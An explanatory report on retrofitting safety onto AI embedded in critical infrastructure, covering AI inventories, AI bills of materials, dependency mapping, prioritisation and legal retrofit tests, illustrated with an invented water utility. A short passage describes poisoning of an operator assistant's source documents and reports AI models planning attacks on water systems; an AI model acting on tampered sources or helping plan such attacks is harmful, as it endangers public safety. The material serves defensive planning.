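# Retrofitting safety onto AI already embedded in critical infrastructure

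## What AI infrastructure already relies on, and why its safety was not settled first

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy, such as power, water, transport, hospitals and payments. In the United States, private companies make up about 80% of the owners and operators, according to OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*. Keeping these services safe is therefore mostly the job of company engineers and managers, and regulators are less directly involved.

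Such organisations use office computing for email, billing and records, and operational technology (OT) to run physical equipment. OT consists of the computers and controllers that open valves, start pumps and trip circuit breakers. Staff can usually correct a wrong bill the next morning, but by then water with the wrong chlorine dose has already reached people's kitchens.

Operators have added AI to both. Some of it is now embedded, meaning that a running service relies on it, whether or not anyone planned that. Engineers would normally want assurance before a service came to depend on a new component. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Services came to depend on much of the embedded AI before engineers had that assurance. The remaining option is a retrofit, which adds safety measures to a system already in service.

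### Three kinds of embedded AI

Some embedded AI consists of predictive or control models inside plant systems. One large example is the Hwaseong plant of K-water, South Korea's state-owned water company, where visitors from the American Water Works Association (AWWA) saw AI running the inlet valves, chemical dosing, filtration and energy use. According to slides from the Korea Green Growth Trust Fund (2025), the chlorination software takes in the chlorine remaining in the water, the current injection rate and the temperature. It predicts how long the water will stay in the sedimentation basin and how much chlorine will evaporate, then sets the injection rate accordingly.

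The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's notes on the same plant describe human involvement in the calculated chemical rates as minimal. The plant has 25 employees and can treat 260,000 cubic metres a day. According to a 2023 award citation reproduced in Aquatech's *K-Water teams up with OpenAI for water management*, more than 40 other K-water sites were to follow. The citation, which is not an audit, also credits the plant with a 19% cut in chemical use. In the power sector, equivalent models forecast load and weather and predict outages, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

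Hosted language models enter a service through its staff. A language model produces text in reply to text, and a hosted one, such as ChatGPT or Copilot, runs on its supplier's computers, so the supplier decides when to change or withdraw it. About 21% of American businesses reported that employees had used such generative AI tools for work, according to national figures in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Some hospitals have gone further and built generative AI into the electronic health record. JUCM, an urgent-care medicine journal, reports a national survey in which 31.5% of acute care hospitals had done so in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to within a year.

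Control rooms are a harder setting. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from a US national energy laboratory, describes eGridGPT, a research assistant that joins language models to a simulated copy of the grid. One intended use is helping operators handle alarms, which arrive at a rate of 1,000 an hour according to the slides. A person must still act on the model's text before it affects the equipment, but an operator facing that many alarms has little time to check the advice.

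Agents can act in other software. The American Public Power Association uses IBM's definition of an agentic system as one that can accomplish a specific goal with limited supervision. In 2025 California's grid operator, CAISO, began piloting a set of four agents called Genie to help manage outages. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reported that operators tested the agents one at a time because they did not want to release one large system and check its accuracy afterwards. According to a notice of the same title from the supplier, OATI, the agents extract information, validate outage records and draft reports, and they run in OATI's private data centres. By 2026 OATI and CAISO were presenting their experience to other engineers at a conference panel, according to OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. The tasks are clerical, but grid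 staff plan around outage records, so a false validation could eventually have physical consequences.

### How much of it there is

Estimates of AI adoption in the American economy at the end of 2025 ranged from 18% to 78%, and both figures came from competent surveys. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, explains the difference. The lower figure, from a Census Bureau survey, is the share of firms that use AI, with each firm counted once regardless of size. The higher figure, from a survey of executives, is the share of the labour force that works at firms with AI. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers, and they are also the heaviest adopters, so much of the gap probably comes from counting workers rather than firms.

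Survey wording also affects reported adoption. Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked about AI use "in producing goods or services"; it then asked about use in any business function. Reported adoption in manufacturing was 7.5 percentage points higher in the new series than in the old, a jump of 159%, and hardly any of that increase can have come from the factory floor. Using the broader question, the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts overall use between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026.

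Figures for infrastructure itself are more scattered. In the European Union, 34% of electricity and utility companies used at least one AI technology in 2025, against 20% of all companies, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* reports that 62% of utilities use AI to forecast energy demand. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), a survey of 100 water professionals, calls AI adoption in their field "almost nonexistent". The figures also depend on how broadly adoption is defined. In Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), a vendor-sponsored survey, 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for OT security, and 7.9% had deployed it for several uses.

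These surveys measure use, which is a poor measure of reliance. A water company whose marketing staff draft leaflets with a chatbot can count the same as one that uses a model to control its chlorine pumps. The general figures probably overstate AI use in OT, since the NC Department of Commerce finds AI concentrated in sales, marketing and strategy and less common in production and distribution. They may also miss some of that use, because about one respondent in ten in the Census survey did not know whether the firm used AI. New York's utility regulator evidently wanted more detail than surveys provide when it ordered companies in September 2026 to list every AI system in their operations.

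Hospitals provide the most useful numbers, because their survey covers what the models do, where they came from and who checks them. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI within their records system in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Of the hospitals using it, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, but only 58% evaluated or monitored all or most of them after installation. The response rate was 51%. The researchers weighted the answers for characteristics such as hospital size and ownership, but hospitals that keep poor track of their AI may also have been less likely to respond, so the true share with thorough monitoring could well be lower.

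### How reliance got ahead of assurance

Upgrades to essential services used to follow a predictable cycle of planning, procurement, testing, deployment and gradual integration. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* argues that AI broke this cycle because competitive pressure and the promise of efficiency drove adoption faster than oversight could follow. A survey of utilities and oil and gas companies reported by S&P Global (2026) likewise found that AI's spread had not always been strategically planned or well managed.

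Part of the reason safety was not settled first is that AI often arrives as an addition to software already in use. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 80% used models from the company that supplied their records system. CAISO already relied on OATI's outage software when OATI offered it Genie. Such an addition may not get the scrutiny that a new machine would, because the contract, login and support desk are already in place. Staff also bring in other tools on their own. In a voluntary survey of the water industry in autumn 2025, 49% said they had no policy governing AI use, according to AWWA's *Infrastructure replacement, financing remain top challenges for water industry* (2026). Water Finance & Management's *Familiar issues top AWWA's State of the Water Industry report* gives the number of respondents as 2,171.

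Operators also had little guidance to test against. Government cyber agencies issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology only in December 2025, two years after Hwaseong won its prize. An operator who wanted to test its AI properly in 2022 would have had to invent much of the method. Some operators did take care, as CAISO's agent-by-agent testing shows.

### The case for correcting it now

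Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue in *Load-Bearing* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, December 2026) that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats that they have struggled with ever since. They consider the stakes higher this time. A faulty model at a bank might send an unneeded fraud alert, but a faulty control system at a utility might cut off the power or the water.

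They add that the grid, transport and communications networks increasingly use AI, which itself depends on data centres, power, water and telecommunications. A power failure that takes a data centre offline may also disable the hosted tool that grid operators were counting on to sort through the alarms. Kolasky had called for stress tests of the infrastructure behind AI in an earlier article, *From Code to Concrete*, so that a failure in one component does not spread into a systemwide outage.

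Third, Pendleton and colleagues want remedies in place before AI is so embedded in these systems that reversing course becomes difficult and prohibitively expensive. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to intervene.

The two-way dependence is hard to dispute. The claim about pace is harder to check because the adoption figures are so loose, and if water utilities really have barely begun using AI, many of them can still complete safety assurance before deploying it. The claim about cost is a forecast, and because methods for testing AI are improving, an operator who waits may find the testing cheaper. But that operator would still have to retrain staff who have forgotten how to do a job by hand, and rework the schedules and alarm settings that people have built around a model's output. The argument for haste is therefore strongest for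 models directly involved in running a physical process, and much weaker for a chatbot that staff could stop using next week.

### An invented water utility

A made-up case makes it possible to work through the numbers. The water utility here is invented, and so are its three models.

Model A forecasts demand for water and sets the pumping to match. Model B adjusts the chlorine dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Over three years it has made roughly 315,000 of these decisions without a recorded dangerous error. Model C is a hosted language model that advises operators on alarms, and the operators decide what to do.

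Model B's record sounds excellent, but it includes only the problems that someone wrote down. If an operator noticed an odd dose and corrected it without recording it, the record would look the same. The record therefore can't settle whether the model is safe, though the utility's managers may feel that it does.

### Why a retrofit is harder than a new design

The designer of a new plant can test a dosing model before anyone drinks the water, or decide not to use one. The invented utility is already supplying customers, so it has to test model B alongside the live process or during short gaps in operation. Hauptman, writing about staffing in critical infrastructure, notes that these sectors depend on uninterrupted operation and on one another, and that providing continuous service gives their staff a heavy workload. At the utility, the few people who understand the dosing well enough to run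 the tests are busy keeping the plant going.

Documentation is often missing. An engineer assessing model B would want to know which data its developers trained it on, what range of water conditions those data covered, and who approved its limits. If the model came as a feature in a software upgrade, the utility may never have received this information, and the employee who configured the model may have left.

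Some services also lack a baseline, a measurement of how they performed before the AI. If the utility didn't log how often operators set a poor chlorine dose in the years before model B, nobody can now say whether the model is safer than the operators were. Switching it off for a few months to find out would mean experimenting on the public, with operators who are out of practice.

Other systems have meanwhile adapted to model A. Its pumping schedule affects how long water stands in tanks, and chlorine decays as the water stands. For three years, model B has dosed water pumped on that schedule, so an engineer who improves the pumping could make the dosing worse without changing model B. People adapt too. A shift that uses model C to help with alarms may come to run with fewer experienced staff.

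The operator may not control changes to the AI. The supplier of model C can alter it overnight, so last month's test results may describe an older version. Operators can also lack control over software inside a plant. *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant Background*, by BlueDot Network, reports that K-water selected sixteen small and medium-sized companies to deliver the AI at Hwaseong, including two for autonomous operation and six for energy management. An operator who wants one change may first have to find out which company's code to alter.

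The operator first finds the AI and maps what depends on it, then decides what to fix first and what to switch off. For the models that stay, the operator gathers evidence and limits what they can do. Staff must still be able to run the service without the models. The operator then handles updates as conditions and models change, and needs a tested way to roll a model back or remove it. Each step should leave a record that an inspector can check.

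## Finding the AI in use and mapping what depends on it

Someone has to record that a model is in use before anyone can test or limit it. Organisations preparing for the Year 2000 date problem also began by listing the software they ran. New York is auditing how utilities use AI, citing risk in a "growing dependency" (quoted in Utility Dive).

Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, argues that operators should be able to see what is happening in their plants before AI makes them more complicated. Lee writes that too many industrial sites can't work out the cause of an incident because they didn't collect enough data from their equipment. Lee is chief executive of Dragos, which sells monitoring for operational technology, so the advice to install monitoring first also promotes the company's product. Dragos's own report found that companies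 with comprehensive visibility detected and contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 across the industry. Companies that can afford full monitoring probably have more security staff too, which might explain much of that gap. Lee also tells operators to document their AI dependencies, which they can do without buying anything.

### Searching for it

Searching for "AI" can miss systems, because a supplier may sell its model as "optimisation" and a plant engineer who has worked with it for years may think of it as part of the pump. It works better to look for any software that predicts, recommends or decides using a method fitted to data, plus any that writes text. This will also turn up some harmless statistical tools, which are easy to rule out.

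Contracts and invoices are the natural starting point because they are already kept together. The search should include renewals, consultants' work and staff expense claims, where chatbot subscriptions tend to appear. It will find AI that somebody knowingly bought but miss most of the AI that came free with other products.

Operators can check software inventories next. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) advises them to build a "definitive record" of their OT, and suggests the existing asset inventory as one source. The full guidance, *Maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, counts software and digital services as assets alongside sensors and network equipment, so a model belongs in the inventory even if it has no dedicated hardware. Engineers can also search servers for model files and common machine-learning libraries, which are rarely on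 a plant computer for any other purpose.

Network traffic is most useful for finding hosted models. Logs of outgoing connections show which machines contact an AI supplier, how often, and how much data they send. In OT, engineers should work from a copy of the traffic, since actively scanning old controllers can crash them. This method can't find a model that runs on a server inside the plant without outside connections.

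Suppliers can fill some of the gaps. The operator should ask each one in writing whether the product contains a model, which version it is, where it runs, what data it receives, which other companies are involved, and whether an update can switch on new AI functions. A salesperson may not know the answers, so it helps to ask for a reply from an engineer. The operator should also record any refusal to answer.

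Then somebody has to talk to the operators, preferably during a shift. Asking "What would you do if this screen went blank?" is more useful than asking "Do you use AI?" Operators also need to know they won't get into trouble for answering. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, uses the term shadow AI for unapproved or undocumented use, such as for troubleshooting, writing code and analysing incidents. An engineer who pastes an alarm log into a public chatbot on a personal phone will leave no trace in the company's contracts or network logs.

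AI that arrived through an ordinary update takes more patience to find. Someone has to read back through each product's release notes, compare its component lists before and after each upgrade, and check which functions the supplier turned on by default. Future updates are simpler to handle if nobody installs a release until the supplier has said whether it adds or changes a model. The Australian guidance also treats change management as crucial to keeping the inventory accurate.

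The overlap between the paper search and the interviews gives a rough estimate of how many systems both missed, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose the paper search finds 12 systems, the interviews find 10, and 6 appear in both. The interviews found half of the systems on the paper list. If they also found half of all the systems, the true total is about 20, and since the two searches identified 16, about four remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. They usually aren't, because a prominent system is easy to find both ways, so the number missing is probably higher.

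At the hypothetical water utility, the team found Model A, the demand forecast, through its own contract and Model C, which advises on alarms, in the network logs. Model B, which sets the chlorine dose, had come with an upgrade to the plant software, and the team learned of it when an operator mentioned that "the system does the chlorine now".

### What each record must hold

A list of names isn't much use in an emergency. Each entry needs an owner who can order the model switched off, along with its version, its data sources, its authority to act and its fallback. The location matters too, for reasons that the dependency map will make clear. The invented utility's entries look like this:

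| | Model A: demand forecast | Model B: chlorine dosing | Model C: alarm advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Network manager | No one until the search; now the treatment manager | Control-room manager |
| Version | Known from the contract | Known from the plant software, but not what changed | Unknown; the supplier can alter it overnight |
| Data sources | Meter readings, weather service | Chlorine and flow sensors; others to confirm | Alarm text, operating manuals |
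| Authority to act | Sets the pumping schedule | Sets the dose every five minutes without approval | Advises; operators decide |
| Where it runs | A cloud company's computers | A server in the plant | Its supplier's computers |
| Fallback | Staff set the pumps from past schedules | Staff set the dose by hand | Staff sort alarms unaided |

"Unknown" is a legitimate entry, and often the most useful one, because the owner can see from it what to ask next. Each entry should also record when and how someone last confirmed it. A supplier's word is weaker evidence than a direct check of the configuration, and anyone relying on the record later will want to know which was used.

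*Secure connectivity for operational technology*, guidance from Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, adds the question of whether a new connection would make the plant reliant on an outside service and so harder to isolate during an incident. Operators could apply the same test to existing AI. Model A fails it because the utility might want to cut every outside connection during a cyberattack, and would then lose its pumping forecast. The NCSC also wants a named senior person to own the risk of each new connection.

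An inspector should ask to see the inventory and the search log, which lists where and when the team looked and what it found, even if it found nothing. As a simple check, the inspector can pick one outgoing connection from the network logs, or one recent software upgrade, and ask for the matching inventory entry. If staff can't produce the entry or explain why it's missing, the inventory is incomplete.

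### AI bills of materials

Suppliers could provide some of this information in a standard form. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. When someone discovers a flaw in one component, an operator with SBOMs can quickly search for every product that contains that component. In July 2026, the American cyber agency CISA and its partners published an updated baseline, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models and the data behind them.

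The two dominant formats for an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) are CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) reports that organisations often prefer SPDX for tracking licences and origins, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities and automating security checks. An operator will probably have to accept whichever format the supplier produces.

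Rajbahadur and colleagues helped write the AI part of SPDX 3.0, which came out in April 2024. Their working group considered 103 possible fields and kept 36. For a model, these cover its identity, version, licence, training and known limitations. For a dataset, they cover its origin, size, preparation, biases and any sensitive contents. The group postponed fields for configuration and deployment to version 3.1 because they were difficult to capture. This is a serious gap for a retrofit, because configuration determines the highest dose that model B may set and which sensors it reads.

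A field is also useful only if someone fills it in. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) generated CycloneDX files for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and scored each file out of 100. The average score was 54 and the highest was 68.7. These scores overstate how complete the files are, because 20 of the points are for basic fields such as the file's serial number, which every file had. Technical limitations appeared in 17% of the files and a safety-risk assessment in 10%. Nearly every file had something in the description field, but only 211 of the descriptions were meaningful. None of the files recorded the model's intended use or its degree of autonomy.

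The tool may partly explain those last two results. Erfan and colleagues used a single generator, and they acknowledge that how it extracts information may affect which fields appear. If it missed a paragraph about intended use, the field would be empty even though the developer had supplied the information. The study also covers only public models with more than 100 downloads, which are unlikely to include a water company's dosing software. A supplier under contract might provide more complete files, or none at all. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that a valid file contains the useful parts.

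Governments have tried to settle what operators can reasonably ask for. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum elements in seven groups: the file itself, the whole system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance*, a notice from the American water sector's security information centre, recommends that utilities use such files to see which external services an AI tool depends on. The G7 list includes these dependencies under data flow. The working group considered a separate element for the system's level of autonomy but decided against it, partly because different countries may deal with autonomy through safety requirements. The operator therefore has to fill in "authority to act" itself.

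The G7 list also includes a hash of the model, a short code computed from the model's file that changes if anyone alters the file. An engineer can compute model B's hash today and again after the next upgrade to learn whether the supplier has replaced the model. The utility can't do this for model C because it doesn't have the file. Under the G7 guidance, whoever writes the bill of materials should enter "unknown" if they can't access the file. That will be the usual entry for a hosted model unless the supplier writes the bill.

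Even a perfect bill of materials lists only what went into a product. It can't show who uses the product's output, because the supplier doesn't know.

### Drawing the dependency map

A dependency map records what an AI system needs and what relies on it. It is usually a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows, in which an arrow from X to Y means that Y needs something from X. Following the arrows forward from any point leads to everything its failure might harm, and following them backward leads to everything it needs.

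On the upstream side, Thapa and colleagues at Australia's national science agency include data sources, the code that prepares the data, the model, the documents it retrieves information from, the software libraries, the hardware, the cloud provider and the channel that delivers updates. Power and telecommunications belong there too, because of the two-way dependence Pendleton and colleagues describe.

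Thapa and colleagues illustrate the risk with an imagined power grid whose operators use an AI assistant that draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets and supplier notices. An attacker tampers with one of those sources. The assistant then recommends a switching action that looks consistent with procedure, and a tired operator accepts it. Other tools reuse the same wrong information, which delays the recovery. An engineer who had mapped only the model and its server would have missed the source that the attacker tampered with.

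Their review draws on 226 sources, of which 65 deal with compromise through data, models and suppliers, and only 23 with failures spreading from one system to another. These counts measure how much researchers have written, not how often these things happen, and the reviewers say that evidence on spreading failures is sparse. They also find that tools for AI bills of materials are still too immature for operators to list their dependencies fully. The case for mapping upstream suppliers therefore rests on reasonably firm evidence, while the most alarming scenario, in which failures cascade across several sectors at machine speed, is so far mostly supported by its plausibility.

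To draw the map, an engineer lists what each model needs, then what each of those things needs, stopping at anything the operator can neither inspect nor replace, such as the regional power grid. The engineer then traces each model's output through everyone and everything that uses it, until each path reaches a piece of equipment, a customer or a decision by a member of staff. Each arrow should show how long the receiving end can work without that input. Model B may work adequately for hours with an old demand forecast, but a missing chlorine reading affects its next dose within five minutes.

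The engineer can then use the map to find single points of failure, meaning points whose loss stops a service however staff try to run it, by crossing out each point in turn and checking whether any working route remains. Where a system has two sources for the same thing, the engineer must mark whether it needs both or can manage with either. A person can do this check on paper for a few dozen points, and a short program can do it for thousands. The American government is attempting something similar on a much larger scale, using AI to model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026).

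At the invented utility, an engineer reading model B's configuration found that it takes model A's demand forecast as its estimate of the coming flow. A contractor had set this up during installation and told nobody. The suppliers' replies then showed that A and C run in the same cloud region, a group of data centres in one area that a cloud company operates together. The main paths are:

- cloud region → model A → pumping schedule → time water stands in tanks → chlorine at the tap
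- cloud region → model A → model B → chlorine dose → chlorine at the tap
- cloud region → model C → operators' response to alarms

A cloud failure can affect Model B even though it runs on a server in the plant, which everyone had assumed would protect it. If the cloud region goes down, A stops producing forecasts and B keeps dosing from the last one it received. As that forecast ages, the doses drift away from the correct amount and the alarms begin. C, which is supposed to help with the alarms, goes down at the same time as A.

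### Consumers that nobody declared

Google engineers described this kind of hidden dependency in general terms long before this kind of AI reached most control rooms. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) uses the term "undeclared consumer" for a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the people who maintain the model. This can easily happen when someone leaves the output in a shared database or log file and a colleague starts using it. A year later, the people improving the model don't know that their changes will affect anyone else.

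Their remedy was to control access. If every reader of model A's forecast needs its own login, the access log becomes a list of consumers. A utility that has allowed open access for years can issue separate logins, then withdraw the shared one with staff ready to restore it. Switching a system off and waiting for complaints, as people sometimes do in offices, is a bad way to find out whether a chlorine pump depends on it.

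The log won't show how people use the forecast. A maintenance planner might copy it into a spreadsheet every Monday and use it to decide which pump to take out of service. The software records only that one person read one page, so only an interview will reveal that the maintenance programme depends on the forecast.

Sculley and colleagues also described entanglement, which they summed up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A machine-learning model mixes its inputs, so a change in one can change how it should weigh all the others. Suppose model A's night-time forecast has always run 5% high, and the engineers who tuned model B trimmed its doses to compensate. The two errors cancel out, and the water is dosed correctly. If someone then fixes model A, model B will still make its old correction and dose about 5% too little every night, even though model A has improved by every measure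 its owner uses.

The arrows can also form a loop. If low chlorine leads staff to flush a water main, the meters register the flushing as demand, and model A may learn to predict it and schedule more pumping, which affects the chlorine again. Sculley and colleagues warned about this kind of hidden feedback between systems that appear separate. A loop is much easier to spot in a drawing than in a table of records.

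The operator should keep dated versions of the map for the inspector and note beside each arrow how someone confirmed it. The inspector can then pick a name from model A's access log and look for it on the map, or ask the person who changed model A last month to show who checked the change's effect on model B.

### When two suppliers are not a backup

A second supplier is the obvious remedy for a single point of failure. Suppose the invented utility backs up model C with a hosted model from another company, and each service is down 0.1% of the time. If the two fail independently, the chance that both are down at once is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which would leave the utility without either for about 32 seconds a year.

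Now suppose that both companies rent computers in the same cloud region, which is down 0.05% of the time. Both services fail whenever the region does, so they are down together for at least 0.05% of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 4.4 hours. That is roughly 500 times the earlier figure. Separate faults that happen to overlap add only a few seconds. Each supplier can still truthfully advertise 99.9% availability, and the utility would not learn of the shared region from either contract. It would have to ask where each service runs.

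A real failure of this kind began late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, in Amazon Web Services' region in northern Virginia. According to Amazon, two automated processes that maintained a database service's address records interfered with each other and left the main record empty, so other software could no longer find the database. Engineers restored the database in about three hours, but full recovery took about 15 because other Amazon services relied on it. Users sent more than 17 million outage reports to the website Downdetector, concerning some 3,500 companies in over 60 countries. Lloyds Bank and Britain's tax authority were among the organisations affected.

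Fifteen hours is about 0.17% of a year, so one such outage would use up more than three years of the downtime assumed for the invented region. The outage also complicates the standard advice to use a second region, because some of Amazon's worldwide functions, including changes to users' access rights, relied on the Virginia region. Pendleton and colleagues say they examined the danger of concentrating essential systems in a few cloud companies as early as January 2024.

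Two suppliers can share more than a region. They may resell the same underlying model, so a bad update reaches both, or the utility may connect to both through a single telephone cable. Even a customer as large as the Pentagon came to rely on one company's model for classified work. A second supplier is worth paying for only after someone has traced both suppliers' dependencies far enough back to find where they overlap. A supplier that won't disclose its region should count as sharing the other's.

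An individual operator can map its own dependencies but can't see how many others rely on the same supplier. The European Union has addressed this problem in finance through the Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, which has applied since January 2025. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep a register of every contract for technology services. If a service supports a critical function, they must also record how easily they could replace the supplier, whether they have an exit plan, and which subcontractors the service depends on. Supervisors collect and compare the registers. In November 2025 they used the results to designate 19 suppliers as critical to the financial system, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

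The register has limits as a way of finding AI. It follows contracts, so it won't show an employee's free chatbot account or one model's use of another's output inside the same bank. Its list of service types has no entry for AI, so a hosted model will probably be recorded as cloud software or data analysis. But it does show supervisors which suppliers many firms have in common, which no single bank could find out on its own. Comparable work on American infrastructure is at an earlier stage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* lists an initial inventory of important cross-sector suppliers among its planned results.

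## Deciding what to fix first and what to switch off

An operator with a finished inventory may have dozens of AI systems but only enough engineers to work on two or three. The operator has to choose where to start, and then decide whether to leave each system alone, restrict it, rebuild it or withdraw it.

### Ranking the systems

The most important factor is how much harm a system could do. The operator should work this out from the dependency map, because product names can mislead. At the invented water utility, for example, a bad "demand forecast" from model A can cause a bad chlorine dose.

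A model's authority to act depends on how operators use it in practice. Model C only advises, but if tired operators accept its advice every time, it effectively makes the decisions. The utility can count how often staff overrule it, although a low count could also mean that the advice is good.

The spare time for a person to intervene is the time before a fault causes harm, minus the time staff need to notice, diagnose and correct it. Suppose that water at the invented utility takes two hours to get from the dosing point to the first customer. Staff need 20 minutes to notice a bad dose, 30 to find the cause and 15 to correct it, so they have 55 minutes to spare. If the only qualified operator is at home an hour's drive away, the water reaches the first customer before the operator can correct the dose.

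Staff can correct only some kinds of harm afterwards. If model A runs the pumps at the wrong hours, the utility pays a larger electricity bill. But if unsafe water reaches customers, staff can't recall what people have already drunk.

The last criterion is exposure to attack. For the invented utility, the five criteria look like this:

| | Model A: demand forecast | Model B: chlorine dosing | Model C: alarm advice |
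|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible harm | Empty tanks, or a wrong dose through model B | Unsafe water across the network | Operators misread a serious alarm |
| Authority to act | Sets the pumping schedule | Sets the dose without approval | Advises, though staff may rarely disagree |
| Time to intervene | Usually hours | 55 minutes, or none if the operator is at home | Depends on the alarm |
| Reversibility | Mostly reversible | Irreversible once people drink the water | Depends on the alarm |
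| Exposure to attack | Direct, through outside connections | Indirect, through model A | Direct, through outside connections |

It is safer to sort systems by severity, and use the other criteria to order those that could do similar harm, than to score each criterion from 1 to 5 and add up the scores. The total can be misleading. A chatbot that posts notices on the utility's website might score 1 for severity and 5 for everything else, for a total of 21. A dosing model on an isolated server might score 5 for severity, authority and irreversibility, 3 for time and 1 for exposure, for a total of 19. Almost nobody would fix the chatbot first. Sorting by severity and then by the other criteria puts model B first.

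Owners also have a reason to describe their own systems as unimportant, and some US federal agencies have done so. Someone else should therefore check a sample of the systems ranked lowest.

### Exposure to attack

Attacks on utilities became a more pressing concern in the summer of 2026. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) describes a wave of attacks on American water systems. US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device that is common in critical infrastructure and was key to those attacks. In Britain, the Telegraph reported that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a power plant and caused a four-day shutdown.

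The damage was limited. Water pressure changed in some American towns, where officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution, and the British shutdown didn't affect the wider power supply. Security specialists told Sabin that AI had reduced the time and expertise hackers need but hadn't fundamentally changed how they get in. An attacker once had to obtain an industrial controller or study its manuals before attacking one.

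Frenos, a security company, then tested how well ten AI models could plan such attacks. It gave the models information about a target, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to work out the steps to a given objective. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of the ten produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the strongest foreign one succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the strongest American one in 5.2%.

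Those were plans, and a real attacker would still have to carry them out against equipment that may not match its description. Frenos, which sells security, didn't name the models, so outsiders can't easily check the result. But the researchers used a fairly simple setup, and better tools might have raised the scores. Even a failed attack can do damage, because industrial equipment can be sensitive to unexpected commands.

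The main lesson for ranking is that obscurity protects a small utility less than it used to. Accident rates based on random faults are also a poor guide to the risk of attack, because an attacker can wait for the worst moment and hit several systems at once. At the invented utility, someone who took over model A could shift model B's doses without entering the plant's network. It may be worth closing that route before anyone has finished studying either model.

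### Leave, restrict, rebuild or withdraw

Leaving a system alone is reasonable if it can do little harm or if staff already check its output properly. Every change carries some risk, and a month spent on a harmless tool takes engineers away from the dosing. But the operator should write down the reason, so others can tell the decision was deliberate, and set a date to review it.

Restricting a system means limiting what it may do, for example by capping the chlorine dose. It is usually the quickest choice, and it can work even when the supplier won't explain the model. But the model can still make mistakes within the limits, and tight limits may block some good decisions.

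A rebuild makes sense when the errors fall within the normal range, where a cap wouldn't catch them, or when the operator needs evidence about the model's development that no longer exists. Rebuilding is slow and expensive. The new model will have faults that nobody has found yet, and other systems may have adapted to the way the old one behaved.

The case for withdrawing a model is strongest when it brings little benefit, or when its worst error would be intolerable and no limit can reliably prevent it. Withdrawal means the operator loses whatever the model did well. A utility might also try these options in turn, restricting a model this month, rebuilding it next year and withdrawing it if the rebuild fails.

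### Two legal tests for a retrofit

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long had to decide when the owner of an approved plant must pay to improve it. It calls such an imposed change a backfit. Its backfitting rule, section 50.109 of the federal energy regulations (eCFR, *Backfitting*), covers changes to procedures and organisation as well as equipment.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may normally impose a backfit only if it would substantially increase the overall protection of the public, and if that increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. A trivial improvement fails this test even if it is cheap. The NRC can also consider the cost of downtime, the plant's age and design, and whether the change is interim or final. It considers whether added complexity would affect safety, too, and it is sensible to ask the same about any new software that checks an old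 model.

This cost test doesn't apply when a change is necessary for adequate protection, the basic level of safety that a plant must provide. The NRC must require such a change. It can also skip the test when it makes a plant comply with existing rules or redefines what counts as adequate protection. If several methods would reach the required level, the owner can ordinarily choose between them, so cost may still affect which one is used.

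The exception's legal history includes a 1987 ruling in which a federal court struck down an earlier version of the rule because it improperly allowed the NRC to consider economic costs, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987). The Commission adopted a revised rule in 1988, and NRC (1998) describes the rule in force a decade later as substantially the same.

British law makes operators justify any decision not to reduce a risk further. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, employers must protect their staff and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had already interpreted that phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed in an underground collapse. An employer may refuse a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

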